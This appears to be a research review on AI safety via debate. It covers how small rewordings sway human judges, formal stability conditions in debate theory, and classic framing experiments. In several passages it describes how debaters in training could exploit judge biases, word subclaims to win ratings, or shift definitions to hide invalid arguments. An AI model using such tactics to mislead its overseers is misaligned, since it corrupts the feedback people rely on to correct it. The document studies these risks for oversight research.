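# Sensitivity of human verdicts to small changes in the wording and content of arguments

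## What it means for a verdict to be sensitive to small changes

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two AI systems argue about the answer, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which is right.

Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People compare answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. When a model produces a long piece of software or a research paper that its raters cannot check, the feedback rewards whatever looks right. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving accurate feedback on such work, and debate is one of several proposed solutions.

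Both systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each system only for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, a system trained to win should learn to tell the truth.

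Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, the judge can choose Bali without hearing about beaches, flight times or the weather in Alaska. A single line of argument is enough because either debater would have steered toward a better one if it existed. It was an open question from the start whether people can judge such exchanges well. The judge in the 2018 paper's one formal experiment was an image classifier, not a person, and it had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% when two debating programs chose the pixels.

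In later versions of debate, one of the systems breaks a large claim into subclaims, the smaller claims it rests on. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a software project. One AI writes the code and the other looks for flaws. Their dispute narrows from the whole change to one function, then to one step in that function, and finally to which version of a library is running on the company's servers. A human can check that last point quickly without understanding the rest. In the paper's proposed protocol, one system supplies the subclaims and the other assigns a probability to each. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out how a developer might use such a protocol to argue that an AI system is safe. One of its key assumptions is that human input,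 real or simulated, rewards correct answers reliably enough.

The human input may well be simulated, because human time is expensive. Irving and colleagues expected a model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most debates, and they suggested checking it by showing the same debates to both the model and people. Some recent work uses an AI judge from the start. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weak language model reads the debate and its verdicts serve as reward labels. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies debate in reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

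Small changes in an argument matter because the verdict becomes a training signal, whoever the judge is. If one phrasing wins slightly more often than another with the same content, training will favour that phrasing, whether or not the side using it is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use the term "judge hacking" for debaters learning to exploit a judge's biases. A model that learns from human verdicts is likely to pick up the same biases.

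### One argument and four edits

An invented example makes the problem concrete. The question is whether an old road bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries, and the judge is not an engineer. One debater argues that it can:

> The bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries. Inspectors found no cracks in the main girders. In a load test, the deck bent less than the design allows. The river has not washed away the ground under the piers.

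The last three sentences are the subclaims, and the debater gives each of them a probability of 95%. The conclusion needs all three. Now make four edits, one at a time, where an edit is any deliberate change to the argument:

- A synonym: inspectors "detected" no cracks instead of "found" no cracks.
- A reordering: the load test comes before the girders.
- A hedge: the river has "probably" not washed away the ground under the piers.
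- A lower probability: the debater puts the subclaim about the piers at 90% instead of 95%.

The synonym and the reordering are rewordings, which are edits meant to preserve the content. The judge learns nothing new about the bridge from either, so a judge who weighed only the content would return the same verdict.

The lower probability, by contrast, changes the content, so the judge ought to respond. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 85.7%. With the subclaim about the piers at 90%, it is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 81.2%. A judge who states a verdict as a probability should therefore lower it by about 4.5 points. Leaving it unchanged would be a small mistake, and lowering it by 30 points would be a large one.

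The hedge is harder to classify. The debater may have written "probably" out of habit, or may know of some doubt about the piers. How far the judge should move depends on which is true, and the judge cannot tell from the text alone.

Whether a small change reverses a verdict also depends on the form of the verdict. A judge who has to choose a side needs a cut-off. The fall from 85.7% to 81.2% makes no difference if the cut-off is 50%, but a cautious judge who would open the bridge to lorries only above 85% has to change sides. So a reversal after a tiny edit is not always a sign of bad judgment, though for the synonym and the reordering it is hard to see what besides a cut-off would excuse one.

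Arguments also differ in how much they depend on any one part. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. If two thirds of the papers do, a few bad ones will not change the result, but if only 50 out of 99 do, a single bad paper overturns the claim. Recent debate theory guarantees success only for arguments that meet a condition called stability, which requires, roughly, that small errors in the subclaims change the conclusion only a little. Stability concerns how an argument is built, and mathematics cannot show whether a person who reads the argument will also react in proportion. Irving and colleagues (2018) suggested that debaters who combine several weak pieces of evidence should state their confidence in each one, but they added that people often find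 probabilistic arguments hard to judge and that only experiments could show whether such debates work.

### Verdict shift and flip rate

Two measures of an edit's effect, the verdict shift and the flip rate, can give very different results. The verdict shift is the change in the share of judges who favour one side or, where judges give probabilities, the change in the average probability. The flip rate is the share of judges whose verdict changes between two readings, in either direction.

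Suppose 100 judges read the original bridge argument and 60 of them decide that the bridge is safe. Later they all read the version with the synonym. Ten of the 60 now say it is unsafe, and ten of the other 40 now say it is safe. The count is still 60, so the verdict shift is zero. Yet 20 people changed their minds, so the flip rate is 20%. In general, if a share *a* of the judges moves toward a side and a share *b* moves away from it, then

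verdict shift = *a* − *b*

flip rate = *a* + *b*

The flip rate is always at least the size of the shift, and the two are equal only when everyone who changes their verdict changes it in the same direction.

Whether the shift or the flip rate matters more depends on how the verdicts are used. A debater in training can exploit a shift, because a phrasing with a positive shift wins more often over thousands of debates. Flips that cancel out give the debater no such advantage, but they make the training signal noisier. The flip rate matters more to someone relying on one judge's decision in one case. If it is 20%, one verdict in five would have been different had the judge read the other version, although some of those judges might also have changed their minds on rereading the same text.

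The measures also call for different experiments. Measuring the shift only requires showing each version to a separate group, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did in a well-known study. They answered real job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés and randomly varied whether the applicant's name sounded White or African American. With otherwise identical résumés, the name significantly changed the chance of a reply. This very small edit shifted the verdict, though most people would agree that the decision should not depend on the applicant's name.

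The closest existing test with debates, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), has the same structure. The researchers had language models argue over who committed the crime in a detective story, then rewrote one side's speeches using rhetorical devices such as jargon and padding. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side. Each of the 369 participants judged only one debate, so the flip rate is unknown, but it must be at least about 9% and could be several times that. The edits were also much heavier than replacing a word with a synonym.

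To get a flip rate, the same judge has to read both versions, and people remember what they read. AI judges are easier to test because each reading can start afresh. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a "position-flip rate" for AI judges that compare two answers, meaning how often the verdict changes when the answers swap places. It was 32% for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and between 11.7% and 14.7% for a family of stronger ones. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested the wording of a judge's instructions. The same model rated more responses as harmful when its instructions described it as a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they used "senior AI safety evaluator" or another equivalent description. Neither result transfers directly to people, but both show that this kind of sensitivity can be measured and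 is not always small.

### The missing experiment

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called for studies of human judges in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), soon after debate was proposed, and asked whether people are good enough as judges. They think of debate as an amplifier that improves the answers of judges who can follow an argument and give up a bias once someone points it out, and worsens the answers of judges who welcome whatever confirms a prejudice. There may be a threshold of ability between the two cases, and they did not know which side of it people fall on.

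Irving and Askell proposed testing debate with people as both debaters and the judge, since the AI systems of the time could not debate in ordinary language. Their own informal trials were not entirely reassuring. In one debate about theoretical computer science, the layperson who followed the whole debate picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. Two of their seven research questions for social scientists are close to this subject: which kinds and wordings of question people answer better, and whether some styles of debate, such as calm factual statements, are easier to judge. They did not ask what happens to a verdict when the same argument is worded slightly differently.

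Language models can now do the debating, so recent studies need people only as judges. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. This is good evidence that people can learn something from a debate, but we can learn little from it about sensitivity. Each participant read one debate in one wording, so we don't know how many would have decided differently if "detected" had replaced "found".

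In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government, assumes that oversight methods such as debate depend on stability, in the loose sense that small changes in the inputs should not produce drastically different outputs. Because proving stability may not be possible, UK AISI asks researchers to test with human participants how "small perturbations" affect these methods in practice. It lists this open problem among the new questions on which it knows of no earlier work. The agenda is part of the Alignment Project, a funding programme that began in July 2025 and whose first 60 grants include work in cognitive science, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

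Psychologists have studied the effects of wording for decades, though mostly with short questions and simple choices. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that researchers have rarely applied this work to the evaluation of open-ended text. Any prediction about debate judges is therefore an extrapolation from the older research, which supports at least four such predictions.

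One view is that verdicts are fragile, and even a logically equivalent wording can reverse a choice. Another is that they are mostly stable, and the average rewording of the bridge argument would change very few judges' verdicts. A third is that people respond sensibly to information in the wording, and the word "probably" affects their verdicts because speakers usually have a reason for using it. Finally, the differences may be largely noise, in which case many of the judges who change their verdict after an edit would also have changed it on a second reading of the original.

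## What debate theory assumes about stability

How much these four views matter for debate depends partly on how heavily an argument relies on any one of its parts. Since 2024, theorists have made this precise with three closely related conditions. These theorists treat debate as a problem in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires. They model answering a large question as a long computation in which some steps are questions for a person, such as whether a study has a serious flaw. They represent this person as an "oracle", a black box that takes in text and returns an answer.

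### The K-Lipschitz condition

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes a protocol in which one debater, Alice, writes out the whole computation step by step. The other, Bob, can stop her at any step he thinks is wrong, and human raters judge only that step.

One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. People will disagree about some studies, so Alice states how likely a randomly chosen person is to see a flaw, say three in four. If Bob objects, a sample of raters judges the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to her estimate.

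"Close enough" leaves room for small errors, and over thousands of steps small errors might add up to a wrong conclusion. The K-Lipschitz condition rules this out. Take any two groups of judges and have both answer the same questions. The computation is K-Lipschitz if

change in the probability that the conclusion is "yes" < *K* × largest change in the probability of a "yes" on any one question

If *K* is 2 and the groups never differ by more than one percentage point on a question, they differ by less than two points on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast two statistics from a survey with yes-or-no answers. A few wrong answers hardly affect the share of people who said yes, but a single wrong answer can change whether the number of yeses is odd or even. They doubt that it is meaningful to ask for a statistic like the second when the answers contain errors.

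The number of human judgments the protocol needs grows with the square of *K*. If *K* doubles, Alice's stated probabilities have to be twice as accurate, and checking one of them takes four times as many raters, just as halving the margin of error in an opinion poll takes four times as many respondents. The theorem describes only this growth, not the actual number of judgments needed. With the constants in the published protocol, settling a single objection would take about 20 million ratings even at *K* = 1.

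### Obfuscated arguments and ρ-stability

Writing out every step of an argument takes Alice a lot of work. A recursive debate, like the one about the software change, avoids this by following a single line of subclaims down to a question a person can answer, so she never has to write out most of the argument.

This saving creates a difficulty that Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of these subclaims is false. Finding which one would take an impractical amount of computing. If the rules require him to point to the false subclaim, he will probably lose, although both debaters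 know that he is right.

The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues makes Bob's task easier by asking him only for a probability for each subclaim. With *q* ranges, he can say that each has a 1/*q* chance of containing the factor. Alice then has to choose a subclaim he has misjudged and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. She does not know where the factor is either, so she can gain very little.

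The same freedom helps Bob when he is the dishonest one. Suppose Alice makes a true claim that depends on 100 true subclaims, and Bob assigns each a probability of 99%. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so she has almost nothing to challenge. But if the subclaims are independent, his estimates imply that her claim has only a 37% chance of being true. To win, she needs an argument in which small errors cannot add up to a large one.

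An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. An argument with a low ρ is therefore robust to errors in its subclaims.

The definition changed in July 2026. The original 2025 version used conditional probabilities, so each subclaim's probability of error had to stay below ε whatever the answers to earlier subclaims were. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, under which each subclaim considered by itself is wrong with probability at most ε, but errors in different subclaims may be correlated.

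The correction makes a large difference. Suppose that nine pieces of evidence support a claim, that any five are enough to establish it, and that each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If that chance stays at 10% regardless of whether the other pieces are wrong, five or more are wrong together less than 0.1% of the time. If we know only that each piece is wrong 10% of the time, the errors may cluster. In the worst case, exactly five pieces are wrong whenever any are, and the conclusion is wrong 18% of the time.

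Under the first definition, errors could shrink between the subclaims and the conclusion. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which presented the protocol to other researchers, gave the example of an argument in which 90% confidence in each subclaim justifies 95% confidence in the main claim. The corrected condition cannot guarantee such a gain, because all the errors might occur at once, which makes ρ at least 1 for any conclusion that errors could overturn.

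### Fractional block sensitivity

Li and colleagues showed in October 2026 that the condition is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that computer scientists already used to study how many questions it takes to check a proof. Li and colleagues built a simpler debate protocol on it.

A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all of them were reversed, would reverse the conclusion. In the bridge argument each of the three subclaims is a sensitive block on its own, because the bridge is safe only if all three hold. To find the fractional block sensitivity, give every sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*) and solve this linear program:

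maximise the sum of all *w*(*B*)

subject to *w*(*B*) ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim, a total weight of at most 1 on the blocks that contain it

The maximum is ρ. The weights can be read as a plan for doing as much damage as possible with rare errors. If each subclaim may be wrong with probability ε, an adversary can make the answers in block *B* wrong together with probability ε × *w*(*B*). Each subclaim is then wrong with probability at most ε, and the conclusion is wrong with probability ρ × ε.

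When an argument needs a certain number of subclaims to be true, the program has a simple solution. Divide the number of subclaims that Alice says are true by the number of them that would have to be false to overturn the conclusion. If two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim and a simple majority is needed, a sixth of all the papers would have to switch, and 2/3 divided by 1/6 is 4. For some particular arguments the numbers are:

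| Argument | Subclaims said to be true | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 papers, 66 in support | 66 | 17 | about 3.9 |
| Majority of 99 papers, 50 in support | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| The bridge argument | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Any claim that needs all *n* subclaims | *n* | 1 | *n* |

The two majority arguments use the same rule and the same number of papers, but the one with 50 supporting papers is about 13 times as fragile. So ρ depends on how the evidence is split as well as on the form of the argument.

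Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Here the dual assigns a weight to each subclaim so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and it minimizes the sum of all the weights, ρ. Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she answered wrongly must form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ, without knowing which ones are false.

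In the full protocol, Alice gives her subclaims and an answer to each. Bob calculates ρ, and Alice loses immediately if it exceeds a preset limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim in the way just described, and Alice has to break that one down. After *d* levels, a person answers a single question. If Alice's original claim was false, she is caught with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has a guaranteed chance of 1 in 64 of catching a false claim, so catching one 95% of the time takes about 190 repetitions. That is still far less work than checking everything, since three levels of 99 papers each lead to 970,299 final questions. If every level is split 50 to 49, the guaranteed chance falls to 1 in 125,000.

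This protocol also gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate, because it holds for each individual question rather than on average over many. Each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on Alice's, and such a strategy is harder to reach in training.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better under their assumptions. If ρ is at least 4 at each of three levels, Bob and the judge together must consult human judgment at least 58 times to be right 95% of the time. The count includes Bob's predictions of what a person would say. The proof assumes that the final questions are all different texts and that the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask.

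### How errors grow with depth

The number of levels, *d*, is an exponent in the formula 1/ρ^*d*, and the limit on errors also grows exponentially with *d*. Suppose the answers at the bottom of a debate are each wrong with probability at most 1%, and ρ is 4 at every level. One level up, a claim is wrong with probability at most 4%. The limit rises to 16% at the second level and 64% at the third. At a fourth level it would exceed 100%, so the theory would no longer limit the error.

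For the final error to stay below 5% after three levels, the answers at the bottom can be wrong no more than about 0.08% of the time. This limit assumes the worst case, in which errors fall in an unlucky pattern at every level, but a debater who is trying to win has a reason to look for such patterns.

### Why instability costs answers and not safety

The theorem about prover-estimator debate has two halves, completeness and soundness, and only completeness assumes stability. Completeness is the guarantee that an honest Alice can secure some minimum reward, and it depends on stability for the reason the 100 subclaims illustrated. Soundness guarantees that Bob can hold down a dishonest Alice's reward without much more computing power than she has. It holds even when her argument is fragile and confusing, because she still has to identify an error in Bob's estimates, and he can choose estimates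 that she cannot tell apart from the truth.

The debate protocol fails to confirm a true claim if only unstable arguments support it. Code review has a similar limitation. When a programmer puts all the logic of a task into one enormous function, a reviewer often cannot tell whether the code is correct. The reviewer can refuse to trust it until the programmer supplies tests, but this excludes good code whose author has no convincing tests as well as bad code.

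In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat instability mainly as a loss of usefulness, because the protocol returns no answer to an unstable question. They add that the protocol would not be very useful if a large fraction of the relevant questions were unstable. Nobody knows how large that fraction is, and they left the sketch's space for evidence on stability blank.

Safety in this sense means only that Alice does not gain from answers that conflict with the human judgments at the bottom of the debate. Soundness does not protect against judgments that are wrong or that depend on how someone phrased the question.

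### Does the condition exclude step-by-step arguments?

Barnes raised this objection in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. The original definition required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. This excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. The restriction is serious because a lot of careful reasoning takes this form.

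Barnes described the requirement as a trade-off between stability and compactness, the size of the argument, and said that what matters is how quickly exploring the argument reveals who is lying. Irving did not dispute the point about proofs, but he answered that Alice must also know the correct answers to the subclaims she puts forward. Otherwise, a debater could rewrite almost any problem in an algebraic form that in theory has plenty of independent evidence, although nobody could work out what that evidence shows.

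The correction and the new protocol change the objection but don't remove it. ρ can now be any number from 1 upward, so step-by-step arguments are allowed, but they take a lot of work. If each claim needs all of its 20 subclaims, ρ is 20, and after three levels ρ^*d* is 8,000, which is also the number of final questions in a full tree with 20 branches at each level. For a pure chain of steps, this kind of debate therefore saves no work over checking everything, and the matching lower bound means that a better protocol of the same kind would not help.

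For some subjects this may be the right result. Li and colleagues argue that we should distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments and would fail if one of them were wrong. Researchers who combine many studies check whether dropping any single study changes their conclusion. This reasoning applies less well to mathematics, where a proof can have 100 necessary steps and still be trustworthy because each step is almost certain. With an ε of one in a million, even a ρ of 100 leaves an error of at most one in 10,000. High sensitivity is dangerous only when the individual judgments are unreliable, which depends on the people making them.

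Barnes also doubted that the new protocol should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated was always a safe option. The difficulty was telling obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that happen to be long and fragile, and Barnes did not think the protocol solved the original examples. Irving agreed with much of this and hoped for more experiments with people. Most things an AI system knows may still have a compact and stable argument in their favour. Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to give but perhaps rare, and that the honest debaters in the early human experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

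### Independent evidence

Brown-Cohen and Irving also suggest that stable arguments might come from independent evidence. Alice asks the judge several questions that bear on the same point, rather than one, and the majority of the answers decides, so a single mistake would not settle the matter. If the bridge's safety depends on the piers, she might offer a diver's report, a sonar survey, a tilt measurement and the results of earlier inspections. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in the 1950s how to build a reliable machine out of unreliable parts.

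Taking the majority works well only if the errors are independent. In the example with nine pieces of evidence, each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and the majority was wrong less than 0.1% of the time. If all nine rest on the same faulty instrument and fail together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single piece would be. A judge who counted them as nine separate confirmations would underestimate the chance of error by a factor of about 100.

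This affects safety as well as usefulness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that once Alice has replaced the original question with a vote, the result can be trusted only if the evidence is independent. The protocol does not check this, and asking the judge more questions of the same sort cannot establish it, because somebody has to know how the evidence came about. The 2025 post leaves open whether people can recognise independent evidence. For some questions, it is also hard to say what independent evidence would be. For example, Jacob Pfau, who worked on the safety case sketch, suggested testing debaters on whether a certain textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when the judge cannot see the book. Arguments about what makes a proof natural do not divide neatly into separate pieces of evidence.

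The judge can also be a source of correlated errors. Suppose the divers, the sonar operators and the inspectors all worked independently, but Alice describes each of their findings in the same reassuring tone. If the tone sways the judge, it will probably do so in the same direction every time, so the judge's readings of the findings won't be independent even though the findings are.

### Stable aggregation and stable reading

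All the conditions so far concern aggregation, the way answers to subclaims combine into a conclusion. The theory does not include what might be called stable reading, the property that a judge gives the same answer to a question when someone rewords it.

Li and colleagues write human judgment as O(*u*), where *u* is the text of a question, and at the bottom of a debate they define the correct answer as whatever O(*u*) is. Most people would call "Did the inspectors find cracks in the girders?" and "Did the inspectors detect cracks in the girders?" the same question. In the theory, they are two texts, and O can assign yes to one and no to the other. Both answers are then correct by definition, and fractional block sensitivity is unchanged.

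The 2024 model is more realistic because a randomly chosen person gives the answer, so it can vary, but each text still has its own probability of a yes. The K-Lipschitz condition compares two groups of judges who read the same words. It doesn't limit how one group's answers may differ between two versions of a text. Even the proof of the lower bound uses this freedom, by constructing a second imaginary judge who reverses the first one's answers to some of the questions and leaves the rest alone. If the "find" and "detect" versions both appeared among the questions, this judge could reverse one and not the other.

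An assumption that similar texts get similar answers would have to cover only edits that preserve the meaning, because a small edit can change the correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention contracts and laws in which a misplaced comma cost companies and governments millions. A judge who ignored the comma would be making a mistake. It is often hard to say which edits preserve the meaning or how large those edits are.

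The theory indirectly relies on something like stable reading, through its rule for combining answers. Li and colleagues require this rule to reject any breakdown of a claim that would give the wrong result when its questions are answered correctly. Suppose Alice could make the bridge argument with either wording of the question about cracks, the other two subclaims are true, and judges accept only one of the wordings. That wording leads to the conclusion that the bridge is safe and the other to the conclusion that it is unsafe, so the rule can admit at most one of them. Someone has to notice which wording misleads people before anybody has answered the question. The theory assumes that humans can easily check whether a breakdown is valid, but this may be the hardest part of the task for a judge who does not notice the effect of the wording.

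Alice also chooses how to word her subclaims. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people rated all negative-sounding claims as improbable and all positive-sounding ones as probable. Alice could then word her subclaims to get the ratings she wanted, and Bob would have to contradict either the judges or his own earlier estimates. Irving replied that whether people would reach good conclusions by examining every branch of the argument, allowing for small errors, is a separate question from whether debate gives the same result with less work. Systematic bias can lead people to bad conclusions even if they examine every branch, so it is a problem whether or not debate saves work. Irving called it a big issue that needs more research.

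Buhl and colleagues' safety case assumes reliable human input and separately claims that small errors do not change the result of the full argument. They expect random mistakes by judges to cancel out during training, so they are concerned with systematic ones, such as errors due to emotion or bias. They also describe a trick that depends on wording alone. A debater can define the same term differently in different subclaims, so that each subclaim is acceptable but the whole argument is invalid. A judge who sees only the last subclaim cannot notice the change in definition.

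People may do some of the aggregation as well. In the 2025 paper, an agreed algorithm checks whether Bob's estimates for the subclaims fit his estimate for the main claim, but in Brown-Cohen and Irving's simplified description the judge does this. If the judge is a person who combines the numbers by feel, the ρ calculated from the structure of the argument no longer applies. The bridge argument has a calculated ρ of 3, but the effective value could be much higher for a judge who loses all confidence in the bridge at the first sign of doubt.

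Where an algorithm does combine the answers, the two kinds of stability together limit how much rewording can change the conclusion. Let δ be the largest amount by which rewording changes the share of judges who say yes to any one question. If the computation is K-Lipschitz, we can apply the definition to two groups of judges, those who read the original and those who read the reworded version. The verdict shift in the conclusion is then less than *K* × δ. Theorists can work out *K* from the argument, but δ has to come from experiments with readers. If *K* is 5 and a synonym moves answers by up to 0.2 percentage points, the conclusion moves by less than one point. If the synonym moves them by up to 8 points, the limit is 40 points, which could reverse a comfortable majority.

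## The view that equivalent wordings reverse choices

The most famous experiments on wording suggest that δ can be very large. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied equivalence framing, the description of the same facts in two logically equivalent ways, such as 90% survival and 10% mortality. In some of their problems, changing the description turned a large majority for one option into a large majority for the other.

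Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, compare these reversals to an error of perspective, as when the taller of two neighbouring mountains looks shorter from a different spot. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), they say such choices violate invariance, the principle that a preference between options should not depend on how someone describes them. Most formal theories of choice assume invariance. Tversky and Kahneman also argue that the violations are "too systematic to be dismissed as random error". If they are right, a debater in training could exploit framing.

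### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and choose between two programmes. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
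|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: chosen by 72% | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will: chosen by 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die: chosen by 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will: chosen by 78% |

The certain option is the same in both rows, because if 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die. The gamble is also the same. Yet the share choosing the certain option fell from 72% to 22%, a verdict shift of 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in other groups, including university faculty and physicians. In a debate over which programme to adopt, the side that chose the wording would have won about three quarters of these votes.

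Both programmes save 200 people on average, and a reasonable person may prefer either the certain outcome or the gamble. It is much harder to defend a preference that depends on whether the question mentions the survivors or the dead.

### Prospect theory's explanation

In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and wording can move that point. The word "saved" suggests a reference point in which all 600 people are dead, so 200 survivors are a gain, while "die" suggests one in which everyone is alive, so 400 deaths are a loss.

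A value function *v* gives the subjective value of each gain or loss. It flattens as gains or losses grow, so the difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and gaining $120, and the same is true of losses. This means *v* is concave for gains and convex for losses.

Under the first wording, the choice is between *v*(200) and a one-third chance of *v*(600). Because the curve flattens, saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so

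*v*(200) > 1/3 × *v*(600)

and the certain option wins. Under the second wording, the choice is between *v*(−400) and a two-thirds chance of *v*(−600). By the same reasoning, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so

*v*(−400) < 2/3 × *v*(−600)

Both sides are negative, and the gamble is the less unpleasant of the two.

*A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives the version of the function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to data in 1992. A gain of *x* has the value *x*^0.88, and a loss of *x* has the value −2.25 × *x*^0.88. The certain gain is worth 105.9 and the gamble 92.8. For losses, the certain option is worth −438.5 and the gamble −417.7. The reversal comes entirely from the slight curve in the function. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, but it doesn't affect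 either choice because it multiplies both options equally.

Such a slight curve is enough because the two programmes save the same number of people on average. If the gamble had a 40% chance of saving everyone instead of 33%, the same function, with probabilities taken at face value, would predict that people choose the gamble under both wordings. It predicts a reversal only if the chance is between about 30% and 38%. Prospect theory also assumes that people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which widens this range somewhat. Even so, the theory predicts reversals mainly in close cases, so it gives little reason to expect one from a judge who finds one debater's case far stronger than the other's.

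The theory also has no account of error. Taken literally, it predicts that everyone will choose the certain gain and the risky loss, but about a quarter of Tversky and Kahneman's students chose otherwise. Kühberger points out that a statistical test on the same data could reject both prospect theory and the theory it was meant to replace.

### Survival and mortality

The disease problem is artificial, but framing also affects choices based on realistic medical statistics. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky, 1982) reports a study in which 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation therapy.

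In the survival version, 90 of 100 people live through surgery, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five years. For radiation, the figures are 100, 77 and 22. The mortality version gives the number of deaths, which is 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report that 18% preferred radiation when they read the survival version and 44% when they read the mortality version. Their explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%.

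The 26-point shift is large, but most respondents chose surgery under both wordings (82% and 56%). The physicians and a group of business students with statistical training were no less affected than the patients.

McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery became more attractive when they named the treatments instead of leaving them unidentified, and when they gave life expectancies instead of the chances of surviving to each date. Unlike the change from survival to mortality, naming a treatment is not a rewording, because it tells readers something new and they may already have beliefs about surgery.

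### Which edits should matter

Tversky and Kahneman thought that some changes of wording do not affect people. Their 1986 paper contrasts choices with ordinary language comprehension, in which listeners quickly convert what they hear into an abstract form and lose track of whether a sentence was active or passive. Similarly, in vision, a white plate still looks round and white from an angle in dim light. Choices are vulnerable to wording because people do not automatically convert deaths into survivors, or the reverse, before they decide.

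So even the case that judgment is fragile gives little reason to expect that replacing "found" with "detected" in the bridge argument would change many verdicts. An edit should matter more if it moves the reference point, makes an uncertain thing look certain, or splits one decision into several, all of which happen in debates.

Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated the effect of apparent certainty with small bets, some of them played for real money. When 77 people chose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, 78% took the sure $30. Another 81 people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% preferred the $30. A third group of 85 faced the same overall probabilities in a two-stage game. They had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where they could take a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, but they had to choose before the game began. In this group, 74%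 chose the $30, although their overall chance of winning it was 25%, the same as in the one-stage bet.

Tversky and Kahneman call this the pseudocertainty effect. Arguments made of subclaims often have the same two-stage form. "If the girders are sound, the bridge will certainly hold" may reassure a judge more than a direct statement of the bridge's chance of holding, even when both imply the same probability.

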